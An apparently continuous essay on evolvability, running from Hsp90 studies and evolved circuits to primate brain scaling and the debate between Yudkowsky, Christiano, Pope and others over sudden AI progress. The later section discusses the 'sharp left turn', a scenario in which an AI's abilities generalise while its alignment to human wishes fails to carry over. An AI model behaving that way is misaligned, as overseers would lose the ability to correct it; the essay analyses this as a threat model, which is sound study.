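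Most of what it does release is useless, and much is harmful. The drug gave the fish many other abnormalities, most of which either killed them or did not last. *Hsp90 Selectively Modulates Phenotype in Vertebrate Development* (Yeyati, Bancewicz and colleagues, 2007) used doses too low to affect normal zebrafish and still uncovered severe eye malformations in one strain. *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change* (Carey, Gorman and Rutherford, 2006) reports a harmless trait in flies, a deformed eye that appeared up to 120 times as often in some lines as in others, with no measurable difference in viability, lifespan or competitive fitness.

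Clear evidence of a benefit in an animal came only in 2025. Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025), in *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, weakened Hsp90 in red flour beetles. Many of the offspring had malformed legs, which they did not pass on, but some descendants had small eyes, and this trait bred true. Under constant light, pairs of small-eyed beetles averaged 24.3 offspring, compared with 18.3 for pairs of their normal-eyed siblings. Under an ordinary cycle of light and dark, the averages were 21.0 and 20.4, too close to tell apart, so the trait would have seemed neutral if the beetles had been tested only in standard laboratory conditions.

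## Simulated circuits and image networks that differ in how easily they change

Researchers have used simulated organisms to study how selection, which depends only on present performance, can produce designs that adapt quickly later. In a computer, they can run two populations for 100,000 generations and vary only how often the environment changes, which would be impossible with real beetles.

### Logic circuits with changing goals

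In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon published an experiment with "modularly varying goals", which change from time to time but always combine the same kinds of parts. Simulated logic circuits became modular when they evolved under such goals, but not when they evolved toward one fixed goal. Parter and colleagues, including Kashtan and Alon, then tested how fast the two kinds of circuit adapt when the goal changes.

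Each circuit had four inputs, one output and up to twelve NAND gates (a NAND gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise). A 104-bit genome specified the circuit's wiring. A circuit's fitness was the share of the 16 possible input combinations for which it gave the right output. In each generation, the program copied the fitter circuits in a population of 5,000 more often than the others and randomly mutated the copies.

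One of the goals was

$$G_1 = (x \text{ XOR } y)\ \text{OR}\ (w \text{ XOR } z),$$

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ. A second goal had EQ, which gives 1 if the inputs are equal, in place of the first XOR, and a third had EQ in place of the other one. The goal switched every 20 generations for 100,000 generations. Control populations evolved toward $G_1$ the whole time.

Each switch reversed the correct output for half of the input combinations. After a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals still adapted to each switch with one or two mutations, often in a single generation. When the control populations had to change goals, they needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations.

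This requires no foresight. Many differently wired circuits compute $G_1$ perfectly, and they all have the same fitness while the goal stays the same. When the goal switches, the circuits that happen to be one mutation away from a solution to the new goal leave the most descendants. Switching back favors circuits that are close to a solution for $G_1$. After many rounds, the surviving circuits have wiring that is close to solutions for all the goals. A constant goal instead favors circuits that still compute $G_1$ after most mutations, and these rarely turn into circuits that compute anything else.

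Modular wiring reduces the number of mutations separating the solutions. The evolved circuits had a separate group of gates for each XOR and another for the OR, so one or two mutations could turn an XOR group into an EQ group without changing the rest. In one circuit that Parter and colleagues examined, two of the 104 bits acted as switches between the goals. Such a bit is a simple version of the signal that releases a complex response in an embryo. Kashtan and Alon had also found that changing goals can make evolution much faster overall. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues proposed a mechanism for that speed-up using a model that can be solved exactly.

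In the populations with changing goals, each individual circuit was easy to change. These populations had less genetic variety than the controls, so their advantage did not come from cryptic variation.

### Goals that neither population had seen

The comparison so far favors the populations with changing goals, because they had already evolved under the goals they switched to. For a fairer test, Parter and colleagues mixed equal numbers from both populations, set a goal new to both, and recorded whose descendants took over.

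Circuits with a history of changing goals won about 75% of the time when the new goal combined familiar parts in a new way, such as EQ in both places. They won about 70% of the time when one part was entirely new, such as an AND where there had always been an XOR or EQ, and about half the time when the new goals were randomly chosen functions of similar difficulty. A 70% or 75% win rate is a real but modest advantage, much less striking than the twelve-fold difference on familiar goals. The advantage increased with the difficulty of the new goal.

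Results were weaker in a second system, simulated RNA molecules that evolved toward a particular folded shape. Molecules that had evolved under changing goals won about 68% of contests when the goal was a new combination of familiar parts, but had no clear advantage when one part was new. Parter and colleagues suggest that any RNA molecule with the right shape is already modular, whereas a circuit can compute a modular function with non-modular wiring.

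They also tried alternating between unrelated goals, but usually no circuit evolved that could switch quickly between the two. A few unrelated pairs happen to have solutions only a few mutations apart. For those pairs, circuits did evolve to switch, but they adapted very poorly to any third goal.

The circuits that changed easily generally used more gates than the task required. When Parter and colleagues then kept the goal constant and applied a slight penalty for extra gates, the circuits' evolvability fell sharply within a few tens of generations. Ranking the circuits by performance and size would have put the most adaptable ones below the others.

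A test on the present circuit could have corrected that ranking. Parter and colleagues made every possible single mutation and sorted the new functions that resulted. They counted a function as potentially useful if it had the same form as the past goals, with one operation on $x$ and $y$, another on $w$ and $z$, and a third that combines the results. Their measure is

$$\text{FV} = \frac{N_{u}\, d_{u}}{N_{n}\, d_{n}},$$

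where $N_u$ is the number of mutations that give useful new functions, $d_u$ is the average distance between those functions and the present one, and $N_n$ and $d_n$ are the same quantities for useless functions. It rose in both populations, but considerably more under changing goals. The test requires no knowledge of the next goal. It does require a decision about which family of goals the next one will come from.

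### Past environments as training data

Machine learning has a well-developed theory of when experience with old cases helps with new ones. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) argue in *How evolution learns to generalise* that the same theory applies to evolution. On this view, past environments are the training data and future environments are the test. A population can also overfit, as a machine learning model does when it matches accidental details of its training data so closely that it performs worse on new data.

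Their simulated organism was a network of genes that regulate one another. It developed from a starting pattern of gene activity into an insect-like adult, in which four body parts, such as antennae and front wings, could each be present or absent. Kouvaris and colleagues defined a family of eight target adults but selected for only three of them, in rotation. The fitness of an adult $P$ with $N$ traits, for a target $S$, was

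$$f = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{P \cdot S}{N}\right) - \lambda c.$$

The first term is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the exact opposite. The second is a penalty $c$ for connections between genes, weighted by $\lambda$. The program followed a single lineage and kept a mutation only if it raised fitness for the current target, so selection could not favor lineages with better prospects.

They began with no connection cost. When the target changed every two generations, the network evolved a compromise that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every four million generations, the network could produce only the first. At intermediate rates it produced all three and, less often, three others from the family, but no rate of change yielded all eight. With longer evolution, the match to the three selected targets kept improving, while the match to the whole family improved at first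 and then declined, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

Penalizing connections changed the outcome. The most effective penalty was proportional to each connection's strength, which machine-learning researchers call L1 regularization. It tends to push weak connections to zero. With this penalty, the network produced all eight targets after selection for three of them.

With only three targets, two body parts can't match in exactly half of them, so they always look somewhat correlated, even if they are independent. Traits within one body part, however, go together in every target. Kouvaris and colleagues explain that the accidental correlations mostly produce weak connections, which the penalty on connections removes, while the strong connections within each part survive.

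Two other techniques, a cost on the square of each connection's strength and random noise in the targets, helped less. Networks that had evolved with either technique, or with neither, could not produce one particular target of the eight, even when Kouvaris and colleagues later selected for it directly. The right cost also depended on the problem, and if it was too high, the network learned nothing. The targets also consisted of independent parts, which suits L1 regularization best.

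Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, takes a different lesson from machine learning. As a neural network grows, its error on new data falls, then rises until the network has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Statisticians had not expected the second fall, because they thought a model with more adjustable parameters than its data required would memorize the data. When a network has more parameters than it needs, very many settings fit the data equally well, and training tends to find simple ones because they occupy more of the space of possible settings.

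Frank infers that more complex gene regulation should make organisms better at generalizing. Yeast should do better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better still. Within an organism, old regulatory circuits should work across a wider range of conditions than recent ones. The article has no new data to test these predictions.

A large network with few active connections could fit both accounts, since Frank is concerned with how many parameters are available and Kouvaris and colleagues with how many the network uses. But their network already had well over a hundred possible connections for three targets, and it overfitted when connections were not penalized. This suggests that spare parameters alone do not prevent overfitting, though it does not refute Frank, because Kouvaris and colleagues did not try much larger networks. Frank also argues that biology penalizes complexity only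 weakly. If so, the penalty that worked so well in the simulation may be too weak to matter in real organisms.

### Modules without changing goals

Connection costs also provide a rival explanation of modularity. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks to solve fixed logic problems that divide cleanly into parts, including one with five separate XOR problems. Networks selected for both performance and low connection cost developed a separate module for each part in nearly every trial, while those selected for performance alone almost never did. The networks selected for low connection cost also performed better.

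Living things provide evidence for both explanations. Bacteria from changing environments usually have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria from stable ones, as Kashtan and Alon's explanation predicts. But the genes that help lay out the segments of an insect embryo also form a well-known module, even though the functions they must perform hardly change over time. Connection costs could explain modules of that kind, and both causes may well have played a part.

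Oddly, a penalty created modules in these networks, while a penalty on gates destroyed evolvability in Parter's circuits. The tasks probably account for the difference. A penalty favors the working design that it penalizes least. For problems made of fully separate parts, that design is modular, but the smallest circuits for $G_1$ apparently save gates by sharing them between the parts.

Modules can also arise from the way mutations act. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that if mutations multiply the strength of a connection, instead of adding to it, connections near zero tend to stay there. Modular goals then lead to modular networks, which does not happen when mutations add to connection strength.

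Designs can become easier to change without becoming more modular. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulates gene networks that model hosts and parasites. Alternating targets made these networks readily produce new forms, but modularity did not increase under any combination of settings. A tester who used modularity to measure evolvability would have missed them.

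### Two networks that output the same skull

The clearest parallel in machine learning to the two designs with equal scores comes from the website Picbreeder, where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a small neural network that took a pixel's position and returned its color. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and the program mutated their networks to make the next 15. The networks began small, and mutations occasionally added units and connections. Visitors could also continue from pictures that other people had published. They found most of the interesting pictures without setting out to make them.

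Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took the network that generates a Picbreeder image of a skull and trained a second network to produce the same image. They first rearranged the original network into regular layers without changing what it computes. Then they gave a network with the same layout random weights (the strengths of its connections) and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, until its image looked identical to the original.

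Next they varied one weight at a time and observed how the picture changed. In the bred network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. Most changes leave the picture symmetrical and recognizable as a skull. In the trained network, almost any change breaks the symmetry and distorts the picture in ways that have no obvious meaning. The same contrast appeared with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the bred apple network swings the stem from side to side, while in the trained network changes to the stem, the body and the color are mixed together.

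Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal organization a "fractured entangled representation". The network handles one regularity, such as the match between the left and right halves of the skull, in several disconnected places (fractured), and features that should be independent affect one another (entangled). Plotting each unit's activity across all pixel positions as a picture makes this visible. In the bred network, symmetrical pictures appear in the early layers and persist, whereas the trained network shows no clear symmetry until the output.

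The likely cause is the order in which the features arose. Among the bred skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th rounds of breeding, long before anything resembled a skull, and later features built on it. Gradient descent was used to match the finished picture from the start. An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley suggests that aiming for a fixed picture matters more than using gradient descent. They used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder, but with a Picbreeder image as the target and no human choices, and got much more bloated networks than the originals.

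The difference in order between the bred and trained networks does not seem to come from the type of units or from varying one weight at a time. Picbreeder's networks mix unusual units, such as sine and Gaussian functions, but training with standard units produced the same disorder. Varying single weights could mislead if a trained network spreads each feature over many of them, so Kumar and colleagues changed many weights together, in random directions. The bred skull still varied in a more orderly way than the trained one.

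The evidence is narrow, though, because it consists of three pictures and whether a change is "meaningful" is judged by eye. Kumar and colleagues chose which changes to display, but they published the full set. Varying the weights shows which pictures each network produces with nearby weights, but it does not measure how quickly either network could learn to output a new picture.

The comparison was also uneven. The trained network learned from one picture of a skull, which doesn't show that skulls in general can open their mouths. Picbreeder's visitors knew a great deal about faces, and their choices shaped every ancestor of the bred skull, so it is less surprising that small changes to it make sense to people.

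### Do large models have the same problem?

Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large language models contain similar disorder. Their examples are mostly inconsistencies in behavior. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but it is impossible to tell from its answers alone whether a single procedure for addition had replaced several separate ones or more training had only covered the gaps.

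More recent evidence is also mixed. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, cite a study in which GPT-5's score for following instructions fell by 18.3% when the prompts changed but their meaning did not, and other work that found orderly internal structures in language models for counting, colors and days of the week. They suggest that models may represent well-covered topics neatly and sparsely covered ones badly.

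Their own experiments test whether gradient descent can produce order when training rewards it. They trained a small second network to compress and reconstruct the activity of the main network's units, and penalized the main network for activity that the second could not reconstruct. The penalty is again a form of regularization, applied to activity instead of connections. With it, networks trained on the Picbreeder butterfly became visibly more symmetrical inside, although not in every run. They also rendered the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

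Sheppard and colleagues then measured learning speed. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on half of the 9,312 division problems in arithmetic modulo 97. Such a network soon solves its training problems but fails nearly all the others for a long time, until its score on them rises sharply, which researchers call grokking. With only a standard penalty on large weights, the median run took 98,000 training steps to solve the unseen half. Adding the best version of the new penalty reduced this to 8,000. With neither penalty, the median was 1,255,000 steps. The new penalty alone reduced this to 11,000, though two of the eight runs never succeeded.

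These effects are large, but they are measured in training steps, which leaves out the extra compute that the second network uses. They also show how fast a network learns one task, not how easily it learns the next. Nobody has yet shown that a large model with a more orderly internal structure gains more from a later change than an equally capable model with a less orderly one.

The grokking runs show that visible signs can precede an abrupt gain. In the run that Sheppard and colleagues examined, blurred versions of the final, orderly activity patterns appeared well before the score on unseen problems rose, though the score alone gave no warning.

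The skull networks give an even stronger reason to look inside, because their outputs match at every pixel. No test of those outputs could tell the networks apart, but varying a few weights does so immediately. This test can predict only so much, because in all these results past change helps only when the future has the same structure as the past. Parter's circuits had no advantage on random functions, and Kouvaris's network could produce unseen insects only because those insects combined familiar parts. By the same reasoning, the bred skull is probably a good starting point for another face, but there is no evidence that it would be a better start than the other skull network for a picture with no symmetry.

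## The primate brain, and the argument from human evolution to sudden AI progress

A cow and a chimpanzee both have brains of about 400 grams, and a capybara's brain weighs about as much as a rhesus monkey's. If all mammal brains were scaled versions of one plan, brains of equal weight would have about the same number of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues tested this by turning brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, so that counting a small sample gives the total for the whole brain. By the time she reviewed the work for *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), they had counted neurons in more than 30 species of rodents, primates and insectivores (shrews, moles and their relatives).

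### Two ways to build a bigger brain

Within each group, brain mass $M$ follows a power law in the number of neurons $N$:

$$M = kN^{b}.$$

In primates the exponent $b$ is close to 1, so a brain with ten times the neurons is about ten times heavier. In rodents it is about 1.5, so a brain with ten times the neurons is about 35 times heavier. The exponent can be higher still for a single brain region. For the cortex, the brain's outer layer, it is 1.6 in insectivores, so a cortex with ten times the neurons has 40 times the mass.

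By the rodent rule, a brain of human size (1.5 kg) would have about 12 billion neurons. The human brain has 86 billion. A rodent-type brain with that many would weigh

$$1.5\ \text{kg} \times \left(\frac{86}{12}\right)^{1.5} \approx 29\ \text{kg},$$

or 35 kg with an exponent of 1.6. Humans get by with 1.5 kg because they are primates. Their brains have about as many neurons as the primate rule predicts for that weight, and Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain and in this respect nothing unusual.

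The rules differ because rodent neurons get much bigger, on average, as the brain gains more of them, while primate neurons hardly change in size. The primate cortex also adds long-distance wiring more slowly than it adds neurons. The number of neurons that send a fiber through the white matter (the brain's cabling) grows as $N^{0.841}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons in the cortex, so a cortex with ten times the neurons has only about seven times the long fibers. If the proportion of neurons with long fibers stayed constant, a cortex with ten times the neurons would have to be about 22 times larger.

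The two rules give similar neuron counts for small brains. Based on the 1.5 kg figures, they meet at roughly 4 grams, where either type of brain has some 230 million neurons. At 30 grams the primate type has twice as many neurons as the other, and at 1.5 kg seven times as many. Today's small primates follow the same rule as humans, so their common ancestor probably did too, tens of millions of years before any primate had a large brain. This is the closest biological case to the two AI designs that perform equally well in a small test but differ enormously at a thousand times the size.

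A favorable scaling exponent is not enough to produce a large brain, though. Insectivores' whole brains also grow in proportion to their number of neurons, despite a cortex that gains mass faster than it gains neurons, but no insectivore ever evolved a large brain.

### Whether more neurons mean more ability

Herculano-Houzel suggested that the human advantage in thinking may come simply from the total number of neurons, and predicted that humans have more than any other animal, but a later count found about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, and the elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as the human one. Counting only the cortex therefore puts humans ahead of elephants, but not ahead of long-finned pilot whales, which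 were found to have about 37 billion neurons there, roughly twice the human figure. The whale count used a different method, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all.

Birds support the idea better. Parrots and songbirds pack more neurons into each gram of brain than primates do, which might explain how a crow with a brain of a few grams can solve problems that defeat many larger mammals. So primates are not the only animals with space-efficient brains, and no bird's brain has grown to anything near human size. Later neuron counts also changed how mammals are grouped. Most mammals other than primates appear to share one scaling rule for the cortex, from which primates departed, and this makes the primate rule look even more like a distinct design.

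Comparisons between primates offer other evidence that neuron number matters. Gorillas outperform capuchin monkeys on cognitive tests, although capuchins have larger brains for their body size, so absolute brain size seems to matter more than relative size. But brain mass and neuron number rise together in primates, so we can't determine from these tests which of the two matters. Comparing animals such as cows and chimpanzees could separate the two, but no one has a test that is fair to both species.

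The result is also hard to apply to AI because the nearest equivalent of a neural network's parameters in a brain is the synapses, the contact points between neurons. According to Herculano-Houzel's review, the few available measurements suggest that a gram of brain has about the same number of synapses in every species. If so, the imaginary 29 kg rodent brain would have the same number of neurons as a human brain but about nineteen times as many synapses. Primates would then have the better design per gram only if ability depends on the number of neurons rather than the number of synapses.

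### Energy, body size and cooking

A neuron uses about the same amount of energy in a mouse as in a human, whatever its size. A billion neurons need around 6 kilocalories a day, so the human brain needs 516, a quarter of what the whole body uses. The 29 kg rodent brain would use no more. The primate rule therefore let a head of reasonable size hold many neurons, but primates still needed more food to supply them.

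This may be why gorillas, the largest primates, have brains only about a third the size of a human's. Herculano-Houzel suggests that great apes used extra food to grow bigger bodies while the human lineage used it to support more neurons, since no known fossil combines an ape's bulk with a human-sized brain. A modern human has about 60 billion more neurons than an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain, and needs 360 more kilocalories a day to support them.

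Cooking could have supplied that energy. Cooked food yields more calories and takes much less time to chew, and the primatologist Richard Wrangham has proposed that control of fire made the human brain possible. The estimates below help check the timing. They are based on fossil skull volumes and assume that extinct relatives of humans followed the primate rule.

| Group | Estimated neurons (billions) |
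|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 |
| Several *Homo* species, from *H. rudolfensis* to *H. antecessor* | 50–60 |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 |

The review describes a "near doubling" in the number of neurons between *Homo erectus* and modern humans and links it to cooking, but its figures of 62 and 86 billion give an increase of 39%. A proportionally larger increase came earlier, from around 30 billion to at least 50 billion. Cooking can explain that increase only if some of the first members of our genus already controlled fire, and firm traces of fire that old are scarce. Meat, or food pounded with stone tools, might explain the increase instead. More securely dated hearths would help show whether brains grew before anyone cooked, in which case cooking wasn't necessary for that growth.

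By these estimates, Neanderthals had as many neurons as people do now, and both Neanderthals and early modern humans lived for a very long time without farming or writing. So there were probably two releases. First, more food, from whatever source, allowed more neurons. Later, something else led people with brains of that size to build a technological civilization, far too quickly for the brain to have changed much.

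### From chimpanzees to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the dangers of AI, has long argued that human evolution is a warning of sudden AI progress. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), where "takeoff" means the transition to AI far more capable than people. Yudkowsky answered the essay line by line in 2021 and then debated its author, in an exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). The argument from evolution has this form:

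1. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the brain machinery that humans have, and evolution had time to add only a limited number of genes.
2. Humans can do vastly more, including things such as building nuclear plants for which natural selection never prepared them.
3. So a small change to the design of a mind can produce a huge and very general gain.
4. AI developers are searching through possible designs in which changes like this also exist.

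An AI with 95% of the ingredients of a world-changing system might therefore have much less than 10% of that system's impact, and its successor could arrive with little warning. Yudkowsky describes places in the space of designs where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability".

The brain data both support and weaken the first premise. They support it because they show no new kind of brain in humans, only more of the primate kind. They weaken it because a human has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee (86 billion, against an estimated 28 billion), so the change in size was large even though the change in design was small. AI developers routinely make bigger changes in size. GPT-3, for example, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Yudkowsky suspects that the crucial addition was something like the ability to reflect, on top of the memory and perception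 that chimpanzees already had. Neuron counts can't test this, because they don't measure wiring.

Yudkowsky's favorite comparison is a nuclear reactor. If each neutron in a chain reaction leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, but if it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows until something stops it. The two reactors are nearly identical, so anyone who measured only how much of the final design was in place would have expected nearly the same output from both.

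### What selection was aiming at

Christiano accepts that humans made an abrupt leap but thinks it is a poor guide to AI. He argues that a process of improvement tends to make steady progress on whatever it selects for, while other qualities can change abruptly. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to build up a culture, but AI developers select for usefulness all the time. Usefulness should therefore improve fairly smoothly in AI, even though it did not in apes.

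Evolution did little to improve cultural skills because it has no foresight and acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by teaching others what they know. When conditions changed and these skills became advantageous, a few easy modifications could have had a large effect.

Citrate use in *E. coli* is a good small example of what Christiano has in mind, because it evolved far sooner when survival depended on it. But the early generations on Blount's plates failed to evolve it even under that pressure, so selecting for the right trait did not remove every hidden obstacle.

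The fossil estimates bear on the claim about what evolution selected for, and both sides can use them. Neuron numbers rose over several species, as one would expect if evolution had been favoring larger brains for some time, and technology advanced rapidly much later. Christiano can argue that the trait under selection improved gradually, while the one evolution neglected improved suddenly. Yudkowsky can argue that the danger is just this kind of abrupt change in what a brain can do after gradual improvements to it.

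Yudkowsky's main reply is that explaining away the human case does not show that AI progress will be smooth. Christiano would still need to say what the curve looks like and why. Yudkowsky adds that if evolution reached general intelligence without aiming for it, it can't be very hard to reach. But Yudkowsky concedes that AI may differ from the human case. Because people are trying to make AI general, Yudkowsky expects the curve to look somewhat different from evolution's, and finds it very plausible that general ability will first appear in AI systems weaker than humans. If so, there will be some time to study such systems, though perhaps not much.

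Christiano asked for predictions that would distinguish the two views. He offered one himself, that coding assistants would go from poor to slightly less poor and greatly speed up programming before anything drastic happened. Coding assistants have broadly followed that course. However, Yudkowsky did not dispute that early systems could be useful, and he expected the jump to come afterward, so the assistants' steady progress so far is only weak evidence against it.

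In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's argument by asking why chimpanzees have so little culture. He considered three explanations and gave each a probability of being the main one. Advanced cultural skills may be useless to an animal that is not already clever and sociable (40%), they may be useful but evolution does not select for them (45%), or they may be too complex for such an animal to acquire (15%). Only the second explanation fits Christiano's account well. If either of the others is right, even a breeder who wanted cultured chimpanzees would see little progress for a long time and then a lot.

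Some simple arithmetic supports the first explanation. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$ and then passes it on to one other, the expected number of people who ever hold it, including the inventor, is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

This is 10 when $p$ is 90%, 20 when it is 95%, and 100 when it is 99%. If a species slowly got better at copying, the lifetime of its inventions would grow faster and faster. The formula treats every skill as equally hard to copy, but real skills vary in difficulty, which would smooth the curve. Even so, this mechanism produces rapid gains without any sudden change in the brain.

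Ngo also doubted that developers are as different from evolution as Christiano supposes. The field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's critical book *Perceptrons*. Developers also often cannot select directly for the ability they want. GPT-3's developers trained it to predict text and hoped other skills would follow, so those skills could appear as abruptly as any trait evolution was not selecting for. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that people would continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to their AIs.

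The effect of such an oversight depends on whether more computing power can substitute for the missing idea. If it can, steady growth in compute will hide the idea's absence. But if the idea makes compute more effective, the gap between actual and possible performance widens every year until someone notices. A late switch to a design with a steeper scaling curve is an example. Ngo guessed that AI research had moved toward this second situation as researchers came to rely less on hand-coded knowledge of each task.

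### Culture as the missing piece

In 2022 Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, described a scenario called the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but the training that had kept its behavior in line with human wishes does not carry over. He modeled both parts of the scenario on human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, but once they could think generally, they went to the Moon and invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

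Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that the comparison fails because nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Animals learn far faster than their species evolve. Pope assumes two learning steps a second over a 20-year generation, or about 1.2 billion steps for each step of evolution. If culture saves only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it still moves about 100,000 times faster than genes. These numbers are guesses, and a learning step may be worth less than an evolutionary one, but culture would still be much faster even if the estimate were considerably too high.

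The full argument runs as follows:

1. Human abilities took off when culture began to save knowledge that death had previously destroyed.
2. This had such a large effect because evolution had been wasting almost all of the learning that brains did.
3. AI training wastes nothing on that scale.
4. So the human takeoff is no evidence that AI will have one for the same reason.

Pope's third premise rests on how developers use their compute. They put most of it into one large training run, not into millions of small ones that they then discard. They do train each new model from scratch, but reusing the work from earlier runs would gain them little. If each run uses ten times as much compute as the one before, all the earlier runs together use only about 11% as much as the latest.

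The neuron estimates mildly favor the first premise, since Neanderthals and early modern humans had the neurons but no takeoff. People can also do far more now than when farming was invented, though their brains have not tripled in size since then. One difficulty is that many animals learn by watching their parents, so some knowledge passed between generations long before humans existed. If that had so little effect, animals may have lacked something further to pass on, such as language. Parrots can pronounce words but have no language of their own in the wild, so the obstacle was evidently not an inability to make the sounds.

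In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Pope had overstated the conclusion. If civilization had taken millions of years to develop, at a steady pace, people would surely expect slower progress from AI than they do now. The actual history must therefore count as evidence of something. Pope replied in the comments that this depends on a ratio,

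$$\frac{P(\text{human takeoff} \mid G)}{P(\text{human takeoff} \mid \text{not } G)},$$

where $G$ is the hypothesis that learning systems in general tend to take off suddenly. If the takeoff was almost certain without $G$, because of the wasted learning, then the ratio is about 1 and the human case teaches nothing about AI. Pope has the logic right, but a ratio of 1 requires near certainty about what happened to our ancestors. Someone who thinks the chance of a takeoff without $G$ was only one half should double the odds on $G$. Given how little anyone knows about the origins of language, it is hard to see how Pope could justify near certainty.

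Pope still allows that AI might progress rapidly if AI systems do AI research or seek out new training data for themselves. Mowshowitz's other objection is that both routes look very much like people learning to teach each other, the process Pope credits for the human takeoff. Pope sees a moderate likeness in the second route and little in the first, and expects neither to produce a jump as large as culture did.

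The most useful criticism comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) divides cultural progress into producing and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those without limit. Pope discusses only the first. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell which of their ideas make sense. Byrnes judged in January 2025 that public AI models could not do this to any significant degree, because what they worked out in a conversation did not change their parameters. AI systems have since proved long-standing mathematical conjectures with the help of software that can check every step. Law and military strategy are a harder test because they have no such software.

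This bears directly on Pope's third premise. Even if AI training wastes little compute, it may still lack one of the three ingredients. The AI system would then have hidden capacity in the same sense as a large-brained ape without a language. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes another of Byrnes's comparisons, in which a designer sets up the first humans and leaves them alone for 100,000 years. Because nobody was watching, the result would surprise the designer no matter how efficiently the humans had learned.

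Before large-brained primates existed, a biologist could in principle have discovered the primate rule by counting neurons in a few small species. The fitted line would have given a fair estimate of the number of neurons in a 1.5 kg brain. But neither the line nor a gorilla, with an estimated 33 billion neurons, would have given any hint of writing or spaceflight. Ngo suspects that nobody would have predicted huge benefits from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it.

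## Neural networks that waited for computing power, from 1989 to transformers

The neural networks behind today's AI systems learn by backpropagation, which works backward from the error in the output to find how much each connection contributed to it. The method already worked in 1989, when Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a small network to read handwritten zip-code digits. This was probably the first practical use of a network whose connections were all set by training.

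Neural networks were popular in the early 1990s but then lost ground to support vector machines, which did better on the benchmarks of the time. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples by finding the boundary with the widest margin on either side. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) reports that by 2000 the organizers of NIPS, the field's main conference, had noticed that papers with "neural networks" in the title were more likely to be rejected, while those with "support vector machines" were more likely to be accepted.

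The networks came back in 2012, when one of them won ImageNet, an annual contest in recognizing objects in photographs. Its makers trained it on more than a million labeled images using graphics chips, which were designed for video games and do many simple calculations at once. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and the network cut it to 16.4%. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken about four years, though one year's change is not enough to establish a trend.

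### What methods and data each contribute

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's network and tried to improve it with later methods. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images are probably lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test images, and the original had misread 102. The experiment became a course exercise in Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now"* (2023).

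Some of the later methods helped only in combination. A modern loss function let the network fit its training images perfectly, but test errors rose to 87. A modern optimizer reduced them to 72, and training on slightly shifted copies of the images reduced them to 43. Finally, adding both dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a simpler type of unit reduced them to 32. Karpathy had tried the simpler unit alone in the original network and gained almost nothing.

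Karpathy also trained both versions on about seven times as many images:

| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Methods close to those of 1989 | 82 errors (4.1%) | 54 errors (2.7%) |
| Modern methods | 32 errors (1.6%) | 24 errors (1.25%) |

Modern methods cut the errors by 61% and the extra data cut them by 34%. If the two effects were independent, combining them would leave 21 errors. It actually left 24, about as close as one could expect with counts this small.

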